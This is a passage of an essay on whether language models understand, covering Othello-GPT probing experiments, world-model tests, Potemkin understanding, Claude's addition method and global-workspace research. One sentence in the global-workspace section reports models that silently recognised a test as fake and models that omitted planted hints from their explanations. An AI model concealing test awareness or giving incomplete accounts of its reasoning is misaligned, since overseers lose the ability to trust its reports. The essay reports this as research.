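Now suppose the disc on D4 were white and everything else stayed the same. D3 would be illegal because it would trap nothing. White could still play F3 or F5, and F2, F4 and F6 would also become legal, because each would trap a black disc against D4.

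The crow has heard only "E3". Nobody will ever call D4, D5, E4 or E5, because those squares are full from the start, yet the colours of the discs on them decide where White can play. Later in the game, a disc can change colour several times without anyone naming its square. A habit such as calling D3 after E3 will therefore soon lead the crow to call an illegal move. To be right nearly every time, it needs either something that does the job of a board or many well-chosen shortcuts.

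### The network behind the parable

The crow stands for Othello-GPT, a small network described in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built it in the same way as a language model, but its vocabulary had only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. They did not tell it that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that the game has rules. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games in which a computer had chosen legal moves at random, so the network had no strategy to copy.

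On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A second network, trained on about 140,000 championship games, chose an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time.

To find out whether Othello-GPT had memorised its games, the researchers trained another network without any of the games that open with C5. Black has only four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new network made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen. It can't have been reciting them, but it could have been relying on rules of thumb, so the researchers had to look inside the network to find out more.

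### Reading the board and then changing it

Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property off a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty, using the true boards as the correct answers. At best, the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time, which is still better than guessing because even a random network passes along some information about the moves it received. The difference between the two error rates shows how much the network's training added.

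A good probe score can still mislead. These probes were small neural networks themselves, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the network it was reading, may have worked out the board. A network may also represent the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found this in a single-layer network that chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Probes could read the board from it, but tests showed that its choices didn't depend on that representation, although a four-layer network's choices did.

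Li and colleagues therefore did to Othello-GPT's activations what the friend does to the seeds. They gave the network a partly played game, picked one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. Then they let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they took the eight moves the network rated most likely and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 altered boards, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes. Its predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 mistakes when scored against the same altered boards.

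The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The board with a white disc on D4 would be one of these, because it has three black discs and two white ones, while after the first move Black always has four and White has one. The network averaged 0.06 mistakes with the edit and 2.59 without it. Memory for sequences of moves can hardly explain this, because no legal sequence leads to such a board. The network's answers followed the change, as Clever Hans's did when Pfungst moved the cue, but here the researchers had changed the network's own record of the game.

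When the researchers flipped a disc in one layer, the next layer sometimes flipped it back, presumably because it still had information about the real moves. So they had to repeat the edit in several layers to make it last.

They also flipped the discs on a board one at a time to see how much each affected the probability of the network's chosen move. The discs that mattered most were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. The championship network's choices also depended on many other discs, which makes sense because it learned from players who were trying to win.

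### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues had also tried linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. The probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a more complicated form.

The earlier work had used the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the old labels. Recording discs relative to the current player makes sense because the rules are the same for both players.

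The result largely removes the worry that the probe was working out the board itself, since a linear probe is too simple to play through a game. It also made the model's internal board much easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 mistakes, and could erase one with an average of 0.02.

The parable makes finding a network's internal model look easier than it is. Anyone who plays Othello could recognise the position in the crow's seeds, but the researchers needed the true boards to train their probes and still misunderstood at first how the network encoded them. When nobody knows what the true state is or how a network might encode it, failing to find a model is weak evidence that there isn't one.

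Later work suggests that other networks learn the board too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The network used much the same board record for both games, and a probe trained on one game could edit boards in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. In another test, the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The vectors for the two versions initially had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A suitable rotation raised this to 0.98, while rotating random vectors to fit gave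 only about 0.68. The record therefore seems to follow the structure of the game rather than the names of the squares, much as the word maps of two languages can match even though the words differ.

### A board built from local rules

The crow updates its board by moving seeds after every call. Othello-GPT can't feed the finished board from one move into the start of its next calculation, so it has to work out the position from the whole list of moves each time. It has only eight layers to process as many as 59 moves.

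*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, traced parts of this calculation. One neuron responds when a player has just called A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are already full. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This is often right, and later layers have to correct the mistakes. The neuron doesn't apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Hundreds of other neurons each detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many such rules and has no compact method, though they couldn't rule out that it has both.

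One commenter on the report thought this might be close to the best a network of this design can do. That seems plausible, since a network that can't update its board move by move may have to combine many clues at once.

Some of the shortcuts may bypass the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes correct. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough to identify the legal moves. But when they edited the network's internal board in these late positions, the predicted moves changed to match, with an average of 0.112 mistakes, so the network was still using the board.

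Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. It stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. This doesn't contradict the error rate of 0.01 per cent, which counts only the network's top choice. Cao and colleagues also used linear probes on the network's activations to tell legal moves from illegal ones and to identify which rule an illegal move had broken. They left it to later work to test whether changing those activations would make the network break the rules.

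Whether a collection of local rules amounts to a world model depends partly on the definition. Chawla and colleagues use the term for any internal representation from which you could reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in that sense, however it works out the state of each square. But if understanding means being able to apply an idea to new cases, the method matters. A child who has grasped how trapping works can use it anywhere on the board, or on a ten-by-ten board. A network that learned about trapping square by square would presumably have to learn it again for the extra squares. Levesque said the reader of his short pamphlet was adding because the same few steps would work for longer lists, and rules tied to particular squares don't extend that way.

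### Taxi routes and impossible streets

Even an excellent record of legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until each column holds 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice, so a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Legal moves are much harder to guess in Othello, as the untrained network's failures show, but the example explains why the researchers wanted stricter tests.

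They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as sequences of turns between the borough's 4,580 intersections. The networks nearly always produced a valid next turn, and probes could read the taxi's current location from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time. By the standards of the first Othello experiment, before anyone edited the board, the networks seemed to have learned the map.

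The researchers then compared pairs of journeys that reached the same intersection by different routes and had the same destination. Both taxis should have been able to take the same onward routes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for allowing this, and one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the second network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers.

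These faults mattered in practice for the network trained on shortest routes. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other random valid turns, it completed only 69 per cent of journeys correctly, down from 99 per cent. The network trained on random wandering still completed 74 per cent when they changed three-quarters of its turns, even though its map was the one with the impossible streets. An incoherent map is therefore a defect, but it doesn't always make a system fragile.

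Vafa and colleagues put the two original Othello networks through the same tests. The one trained on random games did well and still produced nearly perfect games however often they changed its moves. The championship network failed at once, and usually didn't detect that two openings had led to the same board. The evidence for an internal board is therefore strong mainly for a network trained on every sort of position, including many that no sensible player would reach. Human writing is probably more like the championship games, since people choose what to write about and leave out a lot.

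### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he knew they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many things besides planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, has also learned Newton's law.

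They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to state the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used a program to look for a formula that fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a single mass. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

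This shows that a network can make near-perfect predictions without grasping the law behind them, but the training task made that outcome quite likely. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed its ellipse, and a network that only had to predict positions had little need to represent forces. It may have learned a coherent geometry of orbits, as Kepler did, without learning any physics.

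Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. When they trained a network further to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. They describe the network as recovering "enough of" the board to work out what is legal. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which edits to the board changed the network's moves, because those tested what the network uses for its original task and this one tested what it can use for a new task.

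### From moves to sentences

*From Tokens to States* (2026) moves directly from the board representation inside Othello-GPT to the claim that language models contain world models too. In support, it cites evidence that Llama-2, a language model Meta released in 2023, represents places and dates in a form that linear probes can read. That evidence bears directly on Llama-2, but the Othello experiments show only that training on sequences can produce an internal model. They leave open whether training on ordinary text does so for any particular subject.

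In his 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel objects to the comparison. He points out that you can play a complete game of Othello with pen and paper, but you can't sweep a floor that way. You can also work out the whole board from a list of moves, whereas no description of a room determines everything in it.

I think the crow's case is so persuasive because of this difference. Bender and Koller's octopus has encountered the word "coconut" but never a coconut. The crow isn't missing anything comparable, because Othello can be played just as well with seeds on a windowsill as with discs on a board. Two crows who took turns on the same grid would be playing a real game of Othello. The case therefore can't show that a system could learn from text what "coconut" refers to.

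Many things people write about are nearly as symbolic as Othello, including arithmetic, computer programs and seating plans. Even in these areas, right answers don't guarantee a consistent model. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to settle the arrangement. But two different sets of clues sometimes leave the same arrangements possible, so any further clue should fit both or neither. GPT-4 often judged such sets differently, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for treating them alike. Developers have since replaced the models in this test, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

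Spiegel suspects that language models turn facts about physical objects into something like grammar. A model could learn never to put "the fridge" before "is in the apple" without representing the size of either, but this would be an inefficient way to learn. With 20,000 nouns, a separate rule for every ordered pair would take 400 million rules, while a rough size for each noun would take 20,000 numbers. Spiegel may well be right that training will probably produce anything easier to learn than a world model, but in a case like this a small world model, the scale of sizes, is easier to learn than the rules. That scale wouldn't enable the system to recognise a fridge.

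Testing for world models is also harder with language. Othello researchers can compare a model's representation of every square with the true board, but Li notes in his article for The Gradient that we know at most a small part of the world model behind a real language model's text. Researchers can probe for a place or a date, but nobody has a complete list of what a story about a restaurant describes.

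### What a critic can still deny

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as an example in its account of understanding, which is based on whether a system has an internal model of the subject. If understanding means having such a model and using it, the edited boards are very direct evidence of understanding. They are also a clear counterexample to the claim that a system trained only to predict sequences can never learn more than surface statistics.

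None of this would persuade Searle, or anyone else who thinks that understanding has to be conscious. A critic who asks for less can still say that having a model of the board is not the same as understanding the game. Othello-GPT learned from random moves, so nothing in its training favoured winning moves over losing ones. Most of us would say that a person who could list every legal move but didn't know that players try to win didn't fully understand Othello. The championship network did learn from people who were trying to win, but it was also the one that often failed to recognise the same board when it was reached by a different sequence of moves.

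## Language models that explain a concept and fail to apply it

Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal but nothing about winning. Most of the famous thought experiments don't allow for such partial competence. Searle's room and Blockhead never give a bad answer, so they seem to lack only comprehension.

Real language models often succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one. A model may define a concept correctly but fail to recognise an example of it, or get a sum right but describe a method it didn't use. If understanding a concept means being able to apply it in new cases, such failures are direct evidence about whether a model understands.

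### A rhyme scheme and the word "soft"

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, the model correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". The word needed to rhyme with "out", but the model chose "soft", which is close in sound to "frost" and "lost". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

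The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. They think no human would give this combination of answers, and that this undermines using human exams to test models.

An exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore identify nearly everyone who has misunderstood.

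The argument can be put more exactly. Call any rule for sorting possible examples of a concept into valid and invalid an interpretation, f, and call the correct one f*. A set of questions, S, is a "keystone" if it is the smallest set for which this holds:

If a human interpretation f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

A model has Potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on all of S but differs from f* somewhere else.

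An exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if the model doesn't misunderstand things in ways that people never do. Suppose people misunderstood haikus in only two ways, by expecting eight syllables in the middle line or by accepting any short poem of three lines. You could detect both misunderstandings with one poem whose lines have five, eight and five syllables, because people with either misunderstanding would call it a haiku. But a system that rejected this poem and also rejected every haiku about snow would pass, because no person makes that mistake and so no examiner would think of testing for it.

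### How often the models failed

To find out whether models do this, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme, nine concepts from game theory, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task and counted each model's mistakes on the concepts it had defined correctly.

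| Task | Example | Average failure rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 27% | DeepSeek-R1, about 24% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a move that is always best | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

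The published failure rate for classifying, 55 per cent, is double the measured rate. The researchers doubled it so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100 per cent. The table gives the rates before doubling, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

The averages combine very different results across subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory. But each model answered at most nine of those game-theory questions, so the figures for single subjects are rough.

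The researchers also looked for contradictions. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 2 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as mistaken ones. That conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than R1, which failed half of its editing tasks but rarely contradicted itself.

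In another test, models that had correctly answered an exam question then wrote related questions, answered them and marked their own answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then described two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and marked this answer as incorrect. On average, the models' marks were wrong by this standard 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum rate of conceptual misunderstanding. That seems too strong, since people who understand family trees also lose count of generations.

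### Would people do better?

The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how large the gap would be for someone who had just defined all 32 concepts correctly. The post also argues that doubling the figures makes the failures look worse, but it mistakenly halves the rates for generating and editing too, which the researchers had not doubled. Its author still thinks people would probably do better than the models did.

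Mancoridis and colleagues answer part of this objection. In their tests, requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as give a definition only modestly improved its chances of getting ten further examples right. They also include mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make. But they chose these mistakes because they were striking, so the selection doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

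Some of the tasks also tested more than the concept. In game theory, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs, without repeating a number, so that an exact number of outcomes met a certain condition. Someone could understand the condition and still miscount. That kind of difficulty doesn't explain GPT-4o's choice of "soft", because it had to find only one word and could apparently recognize that "soft" didn't rhyme with "out".

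### Coloured grids and mouldy food

Two studies from 2026 tried similar tests on other subjects. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The study added five tasks for each puzzle, in which the model had to write a program for the rule, judge five pairs of grids, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid.

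The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public puzzles. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five extra tasks on 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8 per cent of the time. At least one colleague had solved each new puzzle in the ordinary way, but the researchers didn't measure how often people would pass all five tasks. They ran the models on low reasoning effort to save money, so the results may understate what the models can do.

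Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. When they gave it each of the five tasks once, it failed at least one of them 25.5 per cent of the time. When they gave it the same task five times, it failed at least once 20.2 per cent of the time. Most of these failures would therefore have appeared through repetition alone, which suggests that GPT-5.4 was often unreliable whatever the task.

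The researchers also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for the rule but still gave a wrong answer, that answer agreed with the program only 21 per cent of the time. But a wrong answer must nearly always disagree with a correct program. The figure mainly rules out that the models were faithfully following a slightly different rule.

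The other study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), tests models on what people in stories know. A model might recognise that a shopper can't see the mould inside a sealed packet, yet predict that she will complain about it instead of paying. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified what characters knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller on a second set. On a third, a Qwen model did better at applying its knowledge than at stating it. The researchers could recover part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models sometimes had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it.

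Neither study repeated the test of rhymes and game theory, so neither shows whether newer models still fail on the original 32 concepts. But they show that the gap between stating a concept and applying it depends heavily on the subject and the model.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model can also apply a concept well but explain its own method badly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable, and traced how one feature led to another. They found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one route estimated the size of the answer while a parallel route found its last digit.

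| | Schoolbook method | Claude's method, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | About 36 plus about 60 is about 92 |
| Answer | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

In addition as taught at school, you have to finish the right-hand column before you know what to carry to the left. Claude's routes can run in parallel because the rough estimate replaces the carried 1. The estimate must be within five of the true answer. Here 92 is close enough, but an estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

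The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude's reply described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers checked the model's activity in this longer conversation and found that the same two routes had produced the answer 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned the two skills separately. Training rewarded it for getting sums right by any method, and also for imitating the explanations people write, which usually describe carrying.

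Claude's explanation misdescribed what it had done, but carrying the 1 is a correct way to add 36 and 59. Claude also used its actual method outside arithmetic questions. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, Claude predicted 1998. Claude had used addition without being told to add, and the models in the Potemkin study often lacked this kind of flexibility.

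These methods give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers try, and the examples they publish are successes. The methods trace features in a simplified copy of the model, so the experiments that changed features in Claude itself, such as the journal experiment, are better evidence.

### People who can't say how they do it

People are also poor at describing much of what they do, and nobody takes this as evidence that they can't do it. Fluent English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Anthropic's summary of its later research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), points out that you can't observe how your brain adjusts your posture or turns lines and curves into words.

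People also confidently give wrong accounts of their own behavior. Pfungst's subjects were sure that his gestures had no effect on them, although their eyes had begun to follow his arm. Claude's mistake about carrying is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't understand addition, just as a cyclist's bad explanation of balance is poor evidence that she can't ride. The mistake is better evidence that Claude doesn't know how it adds.

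Unlike Claude, which could say what the sum was about but described its method incorrectly, Searle's man can describe his method exactly but has no idea what the conversation is about. If understanding required an accurate account of your own method, the man would meet that condition better than Claude, and perhaps better than most native speakers of Chinese.

### When a report comes from the state it describes

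A model's statement about itself is a real report only if it depends on the state it describes, so that it would change if researchers changed the state. Otherwise, it could still be true by luck, or because people say similar things about themselves. Claude's account of the sum probably fails this test, since it seems to come from explanations in the training text.

In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim cites evidence that models' reports about particular concepts depend causally on their internal activity. Kim uses this to argue that the Chinese room is a poor picture of such models, because the man in the room can't tell whether he is answering a question about emotions or geography.

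Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify which internal states a model can put into words. For each layer of the network, they measured how a small change in activity would affect what the model said then or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in the final layer's activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

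Applying J to the model's activity at one point in a conversation gives a list of words that such activity generally makes the model more likely to say. The averaging is meant to separate what the model is ready to talk about from what it is saying at that moment. For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five, and they found the words "halfway" and "done" in its internal activity. Neither word appeared in the request or the reply.

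Gurnee and colleagues report that only a small part of the model's activity is available in this way. When they suppressed that part, the model could still speak fluently and follow what it read, but it struggled with more complicated reasoning. They compare this part to the "global workspace" in neuroscience. According to that theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

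The researchers selected these states because they affect what the model says, and found that they also matter when the model isn't talking about them. In one experiment, they trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted. Removing the new ethical concepts from its internal activity largely undid the improvement, so the states that would have produced the explanation were also guiding what the model did.

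This may explain Claude's mistake about carrying, since the two addition routes may belong to the larger part of its activity that it can't report, as posture does for us. But nobody has shown this for the sum, and the two studies used different models. A model also may not mention everything it could report. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found signs that a model had recognised a test as fake although it never said so, and models that followed planted hints often didn't mention them in their explanations.

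Anthropic was studying its own models, and its method finds only concepts that a single token can express. Anthropic did invite outside scrutiny, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) set out three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organisation. They think findings about how models work internally make it increasingly hard to claim that the models only imitate patterns of language.

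A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing or property. For example, Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in sums, journal references and tables of astronomical measurements.

The second tier is understanding the state of the world. The model connects features through facts that could have been otherwise, and it tracks changes. One example is Othello-GPT's record of the board. Another is how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while also using a more direct shortcut. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

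The top tier is principled understanding, in which the model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact method that connects them. Kim describes a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. During training, it switched to a general method based on waves, which nobody had programmed and wasn't in its training data. Claude's addition only partly reaches this tier. It has memorised the 100 sums of two single digits, but these determine the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

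None of the tiers requires a model to describe its own method. Kim's scheme does include this ability, because it separates how well a system captures the structure of the world from how well it can report its own states, and both from conscious experience. When Claude adds numbers, it does well on the first and badly on the second.

The Potemkin results are harder to assign to a tier because Mancoridis and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote. GPT-4o may have had no single concept of rhyme, only separate mechanisms for defining, judging and writing rhymes, in which case it would fall short of even the lowest tier. Or it may have had the concept and failed to use it when filling in the blank.

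Models can use the concept of rhyme when they write. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". Suppressing those features made "rabbit" less likely. They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they studied. The same experiment on GPT-4o could show whether a representation of a word that rhymes with "out" was active when it wrote "soft".

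## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers could look inside GPT-4o to find out whether it had a concept of rhyme, and the result might change a sceptic's mind. Searle would keep his verdict on the Chinese room whatever such a study found, because he already granted the room perfect answers and any program. The other thought experiments vary a good deal in what, if anything, would overturn their verdicts.

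| Case | What produces the answers | What is withheld | Could it fail? | Understanding denied | What would count against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | A man following a program | What the Chinese symbols mean | No, success is stipulated | Knowing what words refer to, and being aware of it | No test of its answers, only a reason to think that something besides the man understands |
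| Termite mound | Insects reacting to what is near them | A plan | Yes | Having reasons and adapting to new cases | Termites that sensibly redesigned the mound for conditions new to their species |
| Automatic lift | A controller comparing numbers | The engineers' reasons | Yes | Having reasons and adapting to new cases | A lift that dealt with dangers its engineers hadn't foreseen |
| Clever Hans | A horse reading people's posture | In the tests, the questioner's cues | Yes, and he did | Applying arithmetic to new sums | Right answers when nobody present knew them |
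| Speaker with an earpiece | A hidden person or a chatbot | Any say in the speaker's own words | Yes | The speaker's understanding, as the source of the answers | Equally good answers with the radio off |
| Blockhead | A search through stored conversations | Any way to work out a reply | No, success is stipulated | Applying ideas to new cases | No finding, since the machine is a table by definition |
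| Summation Room | A person with a book of sums | Any knowledge of addition | No, the book is always right | Applying addition to new sums, but only for the giant table | A usable book that gave every total without teaching its reader to add |
| Octopus | An animal that has studied overheard messages | The things the messages are about | Yes, eventually | Knowing what words refer to | A learner that worked out from text alone what words refer to |
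| Thai library | A reader surrounded by Thai books | Pictures, translations and company | Yes | Knowing what words refer to | A reader who learned Thai there without outside knowledge |
| Stadium | 1,400 people passing on binary digits | Any idea of the task | Yes, one word came out wrong | Thinking | As for the Chinese room |
| Flashcard sorter | A volunteer doing a language model's arithmetic | What the cards stand for | No, success is stipulated | Knowing what the replies mean | As for the Chinese room |
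| Crow | A bird keeping a board of seeds | Sight of the real board | Yes | None, since the case supports an internal model | Calls that stayed the same when someone moved the seeds |

The column on failure matters because mistakes are useful evidence. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, show how researchers could use one. If a language model writes "The key to the cabinets are", a probe can show whether the model's internal activity recorded the subject as singular or plural. If it recorded a plural, and the model writes "is" after researchers shift that activity towards the singular, the model probably misrepresented the sentence.

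Millière and Buckner describe theories of representation on which an internal state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. A state that just correlates with a feature of the input doesn't qualify. The Chinese room never makes a mistake, so it provides no errors to examine.

### From one part to the whole

The Chinese room, the stadium and the flashcard sorter share a pattern of argument:

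1. Some part of the system, or some agent in it, doesn't understand.
2. That part or agent does all the work.
3. So the system doesn't understand.

In the stadium, 1,400 people share the work, and none of them knows what it is for. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) had already made a similar argument about a machine with no people in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until you could walk around inside it as in a mill. You would find parts pushing on one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception can't belong to a machine.

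The other cases work differently. Pfungst based his verdict on the horse's failures. Block objected to how his whole machine finds its replies, not to the ignorance of one of its parts. The octopus and the Thai library are about what a learner can get from text, and the learner is the whole system. The speaker with an earpiece understands English but doesn't choose the answers, which shows why the pattern needs its second step. Dennett accepted that termites and neurons understand nothing, but he rejected the inference that the whole they make up understands nothing either.

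In their main replies to Searle, critics attack different parts of the pattern. A few deny the first step and say that the man might understand Chinese without realising it. Jerry Fodor came to deny the second step, arguing in 1991 that in a real computer one symbol has to bring about the next directly, with nobody in between, so the man isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms. It does seem odd to say that a person can't carry out a program by deliberately following it.

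The systems reply and the virtual mind reply challenge the step from the premises to the conclusion. Margaret Boden made the related point in 1988 that people, not their brains, understand English, although they couldn't do so without brains. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) applies the systems reply to language models, arguing that a future system may seem to its users to understand language even if there is "only" a language model inside.

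Supporters of the robot reply accept Searle's argument about the room as he described it, but deny that it applies to a computer with senses and limbs. Supporters of the brain simulator reply similarly deny that it applies to a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Both groups have to explain why the feature they add would produce understanding, which is harder than finding a gap in Searle's reasoning.

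### Changing one detail at a time

Speed is one of the details that Dennett and Hofstadter suggested changing. Kim notes that people often react differently if Block's crowd with radios is replaced by a silicon chip that does the same job in nanoseconds, although the logical argument is no weaker.

Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a reason to distrust slow demonstrations. They imagined someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light and decides that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. Light is an electromagnetic wave, but nobody can wave a magnet fast enough to produce visible light. The comparison is less helpful to supporters of strong AI, because a wave's frequency determines whether we can see it, whereas running a program faster doesn't change the program, so if understanding requires speed, the program alone isn't enough.

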